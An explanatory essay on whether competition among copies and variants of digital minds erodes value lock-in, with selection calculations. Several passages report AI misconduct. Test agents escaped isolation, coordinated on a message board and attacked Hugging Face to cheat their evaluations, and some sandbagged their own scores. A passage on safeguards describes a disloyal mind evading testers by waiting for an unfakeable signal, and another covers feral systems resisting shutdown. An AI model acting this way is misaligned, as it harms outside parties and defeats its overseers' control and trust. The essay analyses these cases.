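# Competition among digital copies and variants as a limit on value lock-in

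## Why might competition undo values that can be copied perfectly?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an artificial intelligence built from scratch or a brain emulation, also called an "upload", which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how it might be done in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would use the scans to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, and a powerful enough computer would run the result.

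Philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that silicon processors could support experience just as well as neurons do. But a digital mind can compete without being conscious, as long as it has goals, controls some resources and can make more of itself.

Digital minds would multiply much faster than people. A human couple can have about one child a year, who then takes about 15 years to mature, whereas a digital mind needs only spare hardware to make a copy that is already an adult. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

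A copy is a digital mind that starts out identical to another, including in its values. A variant descends from another mind or resembles it, but differs in what it values or will do. A lineage is a mind and all the copies, variants and successors that descend from it. Variants could be very strange, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes biological minds as a small part of the space of possible minds.

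### Why copying seems to make values permanent

Human values have changed over the centuries partly because people die. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists death among the reasons past governments failed to last, though the evidence it cites on how much death mattered is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged.

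Software removes that effect, whatever its size. A copy of a digital mind has all the original's values, and error-correcting codes keep copying mistakes close to zero. An owner can store copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all. If long experience has changed a mind, the owner can reset it to an earlier state, or run the unchanged original and ask it to judge its successors' actions.

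Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could make its constitution last. The power would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any task at least as well as a person) to understand and enforce the constitution. It would store the AGI in several places and reload the original to check whether the working versions still keep to their goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them directly. In another example, Stalin uploads himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill writes that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

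The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality is enough to preserve values. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change. Software does not age biologically either, but it still deteriorates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly agree. Error correction protects stored data, but a mind that learns may change its values by correctly processing new information. They still think it more likely than not that a determined institution could practically eliminate such changes by resetting its minds often and having well-tested versions supervise the more experienced ones.

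The argument from competition does not depend on who is right here. It can be made even in the case most favourable to permanence, where every copy starts and stays faithful.

### What value lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as a situation in which powerful actors in a civilisation could once have ended up with many different values, but now all hold values from a much smaller subset. There must also be very little chance that any powerful actor in that civilisation will adopt a value from outside the subset. The definition includes lock-in that eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

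The definition used by Finnveden and his co-authors differs from an earlier one by the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) of key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. The word "impossible" leaves unclear who is unable to change what. Finnveden and his co-authors also want to cover minds built to dislike a certain change, which may be able to make it but never do. Forethought's essay calls their definition the best available. MacAskill adds that, on this definition, society may keep changing after lock-in, as long as the range of likely outcomes has narrowed a great deal. There is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker ways in which early events shape later ones.

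Competition threatens the lock-in of values that somebody chose, but it may end by locking in values that nobody chose. If it eliminated every value except growth, and growth-seeking minds then held all the power permanently, that would also meet the definition of lock-in. Hanson makes a related complaint in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he objects that "value lock-in" covers two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, decentralised competition selects the values that spread best, and these become the most common.

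The strongest claims for lasting lock-in assume the first process. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They mostly leave open what happens otherwise. Their paper opens with several rough pictures of the long-run future. In one, Darwinian pressure drives intelligent life to spread through the stars and evolve towards maximal reproductive fitness. They defend a different picture, but grant that there is a reasonable case for this one. It becomes a real possibility in a multipolar world, where there are many independent powers and none can overrule the rest.

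### One mind, one lineage, a whole population

Values can stay the same in each mind while becoming more or less common in the population. Suppose 1,000 identical copies have each promised to give a tenth of their yearly earnings to charity. One variant works alongside them with the same skills and wage but has made no promise. The computers they run on have room for 1,001 minds. Each year the owner auctions all the places, and every mind spends whatever it has left after any donation on places for itself and for new copies. A copy that keeps its promise therefore bids nine-tenths of what the variant bids.

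This makes almost no difference in the first year, but the ratio of variants to keepers grows by a ninth every year. The variants hold about 10 places after 22 years, about 94 after 44 years, and slightly more than half after 66 years. After 132 years, all the keepers together could not pay for one place.

No keeper broke its promise at any point. Pick any one of them in any year and its values are exactly what they were at the start. Trace the descendants of any keeper and all of them keep the promise too. Only the mix of values in the population has changed. (If the variant descends from the same ancestor as the keepers, then the larger lineage that includes it has changed as well, though every faithful branch of it has not.)

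Fitness, a term borrowed from biology, here means how fast a type of mind increases its numbers or resources relative to others. Selection is change in a population's make-up because some types have higher fitness than others. The promise in the example is a costly commitment, which is a value or rule whose holder gives up some growth, resources or power by acting on it. Value drift is a change over time in the values of a mind or lineage, whether or not the change brings any advantage. Backups and resets work against drift, but they don't prevent selection in the example, because the minds that keep the promise are undamaged and don't need restoring.

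The auction is deliberately harsh, because the number of places is fixed and the keepers lose theirs. If new hardware kept arriving and everyone could keep what they had, all 1,000 keepers might survive and even multiply while their share of the total shrank. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being "outcompeted". A type may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the faster-growing type uses up resources that the other would have put to better use. The second outcome may also end lock-in, because the definition concerns powerful actors and a group with a tiny, shrinking share may stop being one.

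### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom circulated a draft of his paper in 2001 and published it in 2004. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution will probably continue to lead to good outcomes because it has led from simple cells to consciousness, language and longer human lives. First, he objected, past progress may have been luck. We can't rule this out from the record, because any creatures able to study it would find themselves on a planet where things had gone well, however rare such planets were. Second, even if past progress was close to inevitable, the trend could still change direction. He illustrated the second objection with two scenarios.

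In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single faculties of an uploaded mind and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together better and so earn more. An upload that once did its own arithmetic now buys it from a specialist firm. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan its goals and run its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves can carry on for a while, but they are less efficient, and over time the others displace them. The end point could be a rich, intricate society in which no one is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because the machines have no welfare of their own, so nobody benefits from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans in this story.

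In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, digital minds remain conscious. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not help digital workers. Unbroken, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might be the most profitable activity, and the minds that did nothing else would then multiply fastest.

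In both stories, what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents lose to fitness-maximisers, which do only what helps them multiply. Eudaemonic agents keep consciousness and interests they pursue for their own sake.

Bostrom argues that people today can spend a great deal on things that do nothing for their reproduction, with little apparent penalty, because humans are out of evolutionary balance. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do, because our desires took shape in a different environment. Human reproduction is also slow, so the economy has long grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. The number of digital minds could grow exponentially through copying, whereas a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, roughly with the square of time. Without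 limits on reproduction, average income would therefore fall to near subsistence. Giving up a tenth of its income, a modest sacrifice for the comfortable, could then leave a mind unable to pay for the hardware it runs on.

Bostrom wrote that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen," and he saw no strong reason for or against assuming that such outcomes are the default. He concluded that if they are, avoiding them would take a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Almost two decades later, Bostrom and Shulman wrote more broadly that unregulated evolutionary dynamics may not lead anywhere good, and would in any case override the values of existing governments and electorates in favor of whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run.

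That broader version needs a distinction that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents care about. Bostrom's two scenarios blur this distinction because the mind that does the work is also the mind whose enjoyment disappears. But an owner of tireless, unconscious workers could in principle spend the profits on conscious, playful lives somewhere else, so inefficient workers would not be an obstacle to good values. Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is whether caring about certain things puts the owner at a disadvantage, however good the workers are.

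### The argument in steps

The conditions for evolution by natural selection that philosophers of biology have put forward include variation, inheritance and reproduction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Nothing in them mentions genes, or errors in copying. Applied to digital minds with a costly commitment, the argument runs:

1. Variants arise. At some point the population includes minds that lack the commitment.
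2. Their differences are inherited. The copies and successors of a mind without the commitment mostly lack it too.
3. Keeping the commitment costs fitness. Minds that act on it gain numbers or resources more slowly than otherwise similar minds that do not.
4. Nothing stops the cheaper variants. No power or group holds them back, and no one makes up the keepers' losses.
5. Therefore the commitment fades. The share of minds and resources under its influence falls, and goes on falling for as long as the premises hold.

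Premise 3 concerns the cost before anyone intervenes. A tax on variants or a subsidy for keepers counts against premise 4.

Each of the four premises can be denied, and critics of the conclusion differ over which one they reject. The first might fail if an authority inspected every new mind before it ran and reset any that strayed. Bostrom thought this might require a completely static society. Inspection would also come too late if some of the first people to upload were already eager to multiply.

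The second premise fails if a variant's difference does not last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list possible futures without defending them, including one in which moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to the same higher goal. In that future, the descendants of a promise-breaker would tend to return to that goal.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that values might become stable by default if, among other things, AI systems were equally good at gathering resources whatever their goals. Two AIs with opposite goals would then behave alike until they used what they had gathered. An AI that had promised to give away a tenth of its resources every year would not fit that description, but one that had promised to give everything away at the end might.

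Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, disputes the same premise from the opposite direction, arguing that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy because a group can defeat individuals who fight alone. On this account, kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all came out of harsh competition, and some commitments that look like a disadvantage may help their holders compete. This helps preserve values that support cooperation, but does less to preserve a commitment that benefits only outsiders who can offer nothing in return.

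Premise 4 fails wherever someone is able and willing to restrain the variants. But agents who want the commitment to last may still do nothing to protect it, because of a free-rider problem Bostrom describes. A million agents may all hope that eudaemonic life continues, but each sees that its own contribution would make a negligible difference and spends the money on something else.

The premises may also hold at first and fail later. Beren gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without any single type taking over. This is partly because of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes common and others evolve to counter it. If fitness-maximising minds lost their advantage in this way as they spread, a commitment that puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage could fall to a small share of the population and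 stay there. In the auction example, the keepers end up with nothing because the variant's advantage is the same every year.

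## Where would variants come from if copying is exact?

The argument's first two premises are that variants arise and that their descendants inherit the difference. Both hold in biology because cells copy DNA accurately enough for offspring to resemble their parents, but with occasional mistakes. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich on whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection, cites a mutation rate of at most about one in ten billion per base pair in each generation. At that upper limit, a genome of three billion base pairs would gain a mutation about once every three times it was copied. Computers can copy far more accurately than cells, so variants of a digital mind would have to come from something other than copying errors.

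### How error correction works

The simplest method is repetition. Suppose a stored bit, a single 0 or 1, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping before the next check. If the owner keeps three copies on separate devices and takes the majority value, the result is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, it happens about once in a hundred million. After each check, the computer overwrites any copy that differs from the majority, so errors don't build up.

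Error-correcting codes give similar protection to storing everything three times, with less storage. One classic code adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular three of the data bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the combination of failed checks identifies which bit to repair. Repetition would need 12 bits to guarantee the same repair. Longer messages can be protected even more efficiently. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory, the chance of error can be made as small as anyone likes under some assumptions, while increasing storage only by a small constant factor.

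A running mind also has to compute, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. The basic remedy is to break the computation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware and pass on the most common output. To keep the chance of any error constant as the number of operations, *w*, grows, the error rate per operation must fall in proportion to 1/*w*. That rate falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so the repetitions only have to grow in proportion to log(*w*), and the total work grows in proportion to *w* log(*w*). Going from a million operations to a trillion multiplies the work by a million without error correction and by roughly two million with it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out this calculation in *AGI and Lock-in* and note that newer schemes need even less work.

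These methods assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, so only copies stored elsewhere can help. Large accidents are easy to notice because somebody sees them happen or the machine stops working. An accident that quietly removed only a mind's respect for promises would be extraordinarily unlikely. Most computer viruses already multiply without mutating, which is why Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case of natural selection.

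Exact copying makes the first premise harder to satisfy but the second easier. Once a single mind without the commitment exists, error correction preserves that difference as faithfully as it preserves the commitment in the other minds. One such mind is enough to start the process, although more variation would speed it up.

### What error correction leaves out

Error correction does not stop a digital mind's values from changing as it learns, and a mind needs to learn new facts and adjust its habits to do its work. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers two possible designs. If a mind keeps its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, learning might not change them. Human values seem to be a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if digital minds are similar, new experiences might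 occasionally change what they value.

The concepts a mind uses to state its values can also change. For example, a copy that has promised a tenth of its earnings to people in need may have to decide whether a paused upload counts as a person. Two copies with different experiences could decide differently, and each could believe it had kept its promise.

Some copies would come into conflict even if they learned nothing new. Many human goals refer to whoever has them, so two copies of one upload may each pursue their own happiness at the other's expense. This is one reason Finnveden and his co-authors expect purpose-built AI to preserve values more reliably than brain emulations would.

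Owners would also alter digital minds deliberately. A firm with a thousand identical workers will want better ones next year, and the replacements may be a new design instead of edited copies. Its engineers would then have to instil the old values again, which they can do only if they understand how training produces goals. Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to include many such redesigns, whether by people or by self-improving AI systems. They also expect designers to borrow freely from one another, so that a new system descends from several lineages. This weakens the second premise, because a system's traits no longer come from one parent. But it does little to protect a costly commitment, because if one firm finds a cheaper design that omits the commitment, its rivals can adopt the design without waiting for the firm's own minds to multiply.

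Finally, some minds would never have had the commitment, because companies and governments would build digital minds for different purposes. The population would be mixed from the start, even if no mind ever changed. Keeping one lineage's values stable would not change its rivals' values.

### Safeguards and their price

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed proposals for preventing drift inside an institution that digital minds run. One is to reset each mind frequently to a tested state, which gives it less time to drift and means that testers only have to consider short histories. But a reset erases what the mind has learned, so a mind that is reset frequently cannot manage a long project. Finnveden and his co-authors add that imposing frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, and perhaps for AI systems too.

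When work takes long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the others. A researcher might spend months on a problem, while copies that have thought about it much less must approve each insight and design. The supervisors may not be able to tell whether every step is right, but they could block a catastrophic one. This supervision takes extra labour and slows the work. The institution also has to keep testing its minds, and some tests are impractical because imitating years of experience takes a lot of resources. A disloyal mind could also behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Tools for reading a mind's internal computations might expose such a plan. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build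 highly transparent minds.

The institution can deal with random drift by putting the same question to many minds with slightly different histories and doing what most of them recommend. This fails if one persuasive argument has moved most of them in the same direction. For important decisions, the institution could wake many copies of the original mind and give each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If their answers depend on the order, the institution has reason to distrust them.

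Some facts or arguments might corrupt every mind that considers them. The institution could train weak AI systems to recognise this material and keep it away from the rest, and could choose a safe, second-best option whenever a decision depends on it. A more fearful institution might halt philosophy, and then technology as well, so that its minds never face a question their makers had not foreseen. If it halted technology too early, it might never leave Earth, and would then be destroyed when Earth is.

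Finnveden and his co-authors describe their arguments about storing information and defending an already dominant institution as solid. They are less certain that the institution's minds would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could last that long without any growth or progress. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly robust. These estimates concern whether such stability is feasible, rather than whether anyone will attempt it.

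The estimates also assume little competition. A dominant institution can use very inefficient methods to keep its minds aligned, because it can forbid everyone else to run unaligned ones. An institution with equal rivals can't rely on such methods, because supervisors, repeated votes and forbidden subjects all consume resources or slow down learning. A lineage that used fewer of these safeguards would grow faster, at least until its values drifted in a way that harmed it.

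### Drift in current models

Today's language models are far simpler than the minds in these proposals, but they are also software that people copy exactly, and researchers have begun to measure how their behaviour changes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and trained a student model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose the same one. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. If training usually worked this way, a successor could pick up values from its predecessor's harmless-looking work, and nobody who read the training data would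 see them.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the open-weight models they tested. It occurred with LoRA, a training method that freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. In one set-up, a student trained under a model's default prompt named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 13 per cent without it. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent. The researchers could not explain the results from OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning. Traits can therefore pass between models by accident, but this seems an unreliable way for a lineage to gain or lose them, and a preference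 for wolves is very different from a commitment that puts a lineage at a competitive disadvantage.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for drift within a single session. One AI system played the user while researchers measured, from another system's internal activity, how far it moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The second system moved furthest in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, although the simulated user was not trying to trick it. It moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing.

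*ContextEcho* (2026) reports larger shifts in much longer coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. The researchers tested 23 models from 10 organisations. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models presented themselves, so they do not show that the models' goals had changed. The models were also continuing transcripts that other systems had produced, and the researchers did not test whether all 23 would drift in their own sessions.

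They found that compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of an overlong session with a summary, did not reliably restore a model's original behaviour. Starting a new session would restore it, because the stored model does not change while people use it. But the model would then lose everything it had learned about the project, just as a long-lived institution that reset its minds would lose what they had learned.

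A population's values may also move away from the intended ones when few of its members drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports simulated conversations among AI agents assigned personas based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. A persona counted as drifting if its position over all its conversations differed from its position in the first two. On this strict measure, only 1.9 per cent of personas drifted with GPT-4o, and 6.4 per cent with the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the overall mix of values moved away from the assigned mix. Part of the explanation may be that the measure misses any gap between a persona's assigned values and its behaviour in the first two conversations. Selection played no part, since no persona multiplied at another's expense.

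### Do agents running one model act alike?

If copies of one model nearly always made the same choices, differences in experience would produce less variation. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether they do, although it was not an experiment. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

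About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the other 500 were not using the board at the time, so they did not necessarily refuse. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group find ways to cheat.

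That is a high rate of agreement, but it does not show what isolated copies would do, because the agents read one another's messages and gave one another work. When METR sampled 30 of them at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents on the board were also an unusual subset of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, because those that went looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

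Even within this group, agents took on very different roles. The coordinator, which directed work by hundreds of others, had the same task as the agent that founded the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings by one of the investigators, adds that the coordinator had a larger budget. Some agents with little budget left agreed to ruin their own chances of passing so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. Others clashed over shared equipment. Similar dispositions produced quite different behaviour in different circumstances. Whether such agents would come to value different things if they kept these roles for years is unknown, because METR's inquiry covered less than a week of activity in any detail.

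### Is this natural selection?

Even if variants appear, it is disputed whether selection among them would resemble evolution in the wild. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it would. According to Boudry and Friederich, he relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 version of the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in fitness and inheritance. Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three, because there will be many AI systems and people will keep and copy the features of some more than others. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, with altruism limited to special circumstances such as kinship and reciprocity. He therefore expects competition to lead companies and governments to adopt AI agents that are deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

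Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this prediction, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament and pass it on, and breeders decide which ones reproduce. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which is so far true of AI systems. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

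Boudry and Friederich do not think that market competition makes selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators and courts punish them. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its designers cannot fully see how it works. But people bred plants and animals successfully for centuries without knowing about genes, despite accidents such as breeding poisonous potatoes.

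A clever AI might work out what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without designers noticing and correcting the trend. They have seen no compelling reason to expect that. Their answer is weaker if learning or a botched redesign can produce a few selfish systems in one step, because those systems could then pass inspection by hiding their selfishness.

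Lock-in depends less on whether selection is blind than on whether the selectors want to keep the commitment. Even breeders with perfect foresight will remove a costly commitment if they don't want to pay for it. An employer who knowingly hires the cheaper worker every year produces the same result as the auction in which minds that had promised nothing outbid those that gave to charity. Selectors who do care about the commitment must also be able to afford it while competing with selectors who don't. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. An army could select AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

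Boudry and Friederich also concede that Hendrycks would have a point about AI systems that "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and choose their own mates. Systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money might, over many generations, come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were disobedient but not feral in this sense, because OpenAI had launched them. Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent systems which did escape might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection, but each could plan only for the lineages it controlled. They add that feral systems would evolve only if something made them vary. Error correction works as well for an escaped program as for a supervised one, so the variation would still have to come from learning, redesign or differences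 present from the start.

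## How fast would a costly commitment disappear?

Suppose nearly every mind in a population keeps a costly commitment (the keepers) and a few do not (the droppers). How fast the droppers take over depends mainly on how much the commitment disadvantages keepers in each generation, and much less on how rare droppers are at the start. A generation is one round of copying or replacement, which could last years or less than a day.

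### Keepers against droppers

Let *K* be the number of keepers and *D* the number of droppers. In each generation, keepers multiply by 1 − *s* times as much as droppers, where *s* is the cost of the commitment. If *s* is 10 per cent, keepers make 90 copies for every 100 that the same number of droppers make. The ratio of droppers to keepers therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) per generation, whether the whole population is growing or shrinking. After *t* generations it is:

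*D*/*K* = *R*₀ / (1 − *s*)ᵗ

*R*₀ is the starting ratio. This formula applies to the auction between promise-keepers and a variant, with *s* = 10 per cent and *R*₀ = 1/1,000.

Droppers reach half the population when the ratio is 1. For small costs, this takes about ln(1/*R*₀)/*s* generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. If there is one dropper per million keepers at the start, ln(1/*R*₀) is 13.8, and the times are:

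| Cost per generation (*s*) | Generations until droppers are half | Time if a generation lasts one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 130 | about 4 months |
| 1% | about 1,375 | just under 4 years |
| 0.1% | about 13,800 | about 38 years |

The overall mix of values changes little for most of this time. If the commitment reduces copying by 10 per cent per generation, variants that drop it stay below a tenth of the population for the first 110 generations, then reach nine-tenths in about 42 more. Anyone who watched only the overall mix would notice the problem late.

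Starting with one dropper per billion instead of one per million delays the halfway point only from about 130 generations to about 200. Cutting the cost to a tenth delays it tenfold. But making the cost small is not enough for lock-in, which has to last at least millions of years. With one generation a year and one dropper per million at the start, droppers would reach half the population within a million years at any constant cost above about one part in 70,000.

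The cost *s* can be much smaller than the share of income that a mind gives up. The two were equal in the auction because every mind had to spend its whole income each year to go on existing. Suppose instead that minds own capital earning 5 per cent a year, and that keepers give away a tenth of the profits and reinvest the rest. Keepers' wealth grows by 4.5 per cent a year and droppers' by 5 per cent, so *s* is slightly under half a per cent. Droppers who start with a millionth of the wealth would need about 2,900 years to own half of it, compared with about 130 under the auction's rules.

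The disadvantage of keeping a commitment may also vary from one generation to the next. Because growth compounds, the long-run outcome depends on the geometric mean of growth, not the ordinary average. Suppose droppers gain 10 per cent on keepers in nine generations out of ten and lose 70 per cent in the tenth. On the ordinary average they gain 2 per cent per generation, but their numbers relative to keepers fall by 29 per cent every ten generations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an extreme case where the environment rewards completing a task in 80 per cent of generations and observing a rule of conduct in the other 20 per cent. A lineage whose copies all pursue the task disappears the first time conduct is rewarded, so it has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 20 generations. The calculations below make the disputed assumption that *s* is positive on the geometric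 average.

### When keepers can learn to drop the commitment

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, derive a similar law for a population whose environment has just changed. A small share already has the behaviour that now maximises growth, and the rest have the old behaviour. If behaviour is fixed at birth, the expected time to adapt grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over that initial share, divided by the favoured behaviour's growth advantage. Lo and Zhao call the delay due to rarity the "seed penalty".

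The delay stays bounded if the badly adapted minds can learn and pass on what they have learned. In this version, each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the behaviour that maximises growth. If the fraction is 10 per cent, half the gap disappears in about 7 generations and 99 per cent in about 44, even if nobody behaved that way at first. If keepers learned to abandon their commitment in this way, it could disappear long before the descendants of a rare dropper replaced them.

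But learning need not lead in that direction. Lo and Zhao assume that it moves towards whatever makes a lineage grow, much as training moves an AI system towards what its objective rewards. They also study agents that generate several variants of themselves, have an evaluator choose the best, and continue learning from that one. This search speeds up adaptation, but if the evaluator has the wrong target, more search takes the lineage there sooner, and natural selection may be slow to correct the mistake.

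Lo and Zhao present this as a danger because the evaluator may not reward what developers intended. An institution that wanted to preserve a costly commitment would use the same mechanism deliberately, choosing successors for their loyalty to that commitment. This could preserve the commitment within the institution's own lineage for a long time, but that lineage would still grow more slowly than rivals that chose successors for growth.

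Their model also suggests that a partial commitment can slow growth much less than a strict one. Suppose two environments are equally likely and a different action succeeds in each. The lineage that grows fastest divides its copies evenly between the two actions. If a commitment makes 55 per cent of copies take one action, growth falls by about 0.5 per cent per generation. At 60 per cent it falls by about 2 per cent, so doubling the deviation from an even split roughly quadruples the loss. In the auction, by contrast, the cost is proportional to the amount given away.

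### Waiting for a dropper whose line survives

So far the population has contained at least one dropper from the start. If it starts with none, the commitment is safe until one appears and its descendants multiply. Let *N* be the constant number of minds, and let *u* be the chance that a keeper's copy lacks the commitment. This chance includes losses from copying errors, learning, redesign and anything else that happens between one copying and the next. About *Nu* new droppers then appear each generation.

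Most new droppers' lines die out by bad luck. In a constant population, a keeper leaves one copy on average and a rare dropper leaves about 1 + *s*, but the actual number varies. If chance decides whose copies fill the available places, more than a third of new droppers leave no copies. The biologist Ronald Fisher began the study of this problem in 1922. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that he saw that the carriers of a new mutation are at first so rare that they can be studied separately from everyone else.

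Let π be the chance that a new dropper's line survives. The line dies out only if none of the dropper's copies founds a surviving line. When copies are distributed at random in this way, the chance of that is e^(−(1 + *s*)π), so:

1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π)

For small *s*, the solution is close to π = 2*s*, so if dropping the commitment gives a 1 per cent advantage, about one new dropper in 50 founds a lasting line. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version for many patterns of reproduction, provided the advantage is small but not too small for the size of the population. The chance of founding a lasting line is then 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in how many copies each mind leaves, about 1 in the simple model. If owners copied their minds on a regular schedule, this variance would be smaller and more droppers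 would survive.

Multiplying the number of new droppers by their chance of survival gives 2*sNu* successful droppers per generation. Suppose there are a billion minds and the commitment reduces reproduction by 1 per cent. If keepers lose it only through rare bit errors (*u* = 10⁻¹⁵), a successful dropper appears about once in 50 million generations. If learning removes it from one copy in a million (*u* = 10⁻⁶), about 20 appear in every generation.

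A successful line then needs time to spread. The physicists Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher estimate this time in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*. Once a line has about 1/*s* members, it is fairly safe from bad luck, and it needs about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to become a large part of the population. That is about 1,600 generations here. Adding the wait to the spread gives these approximate totals:

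| Chance of loss per copying (*u*) | Successful new droppers | Generations until droppers are half |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | one in 50 million generations | 50 million |
| 10⁻¹² | one in 50,000 generations | 52,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | one in 50 generations | 1,600 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 per generation | 920 |

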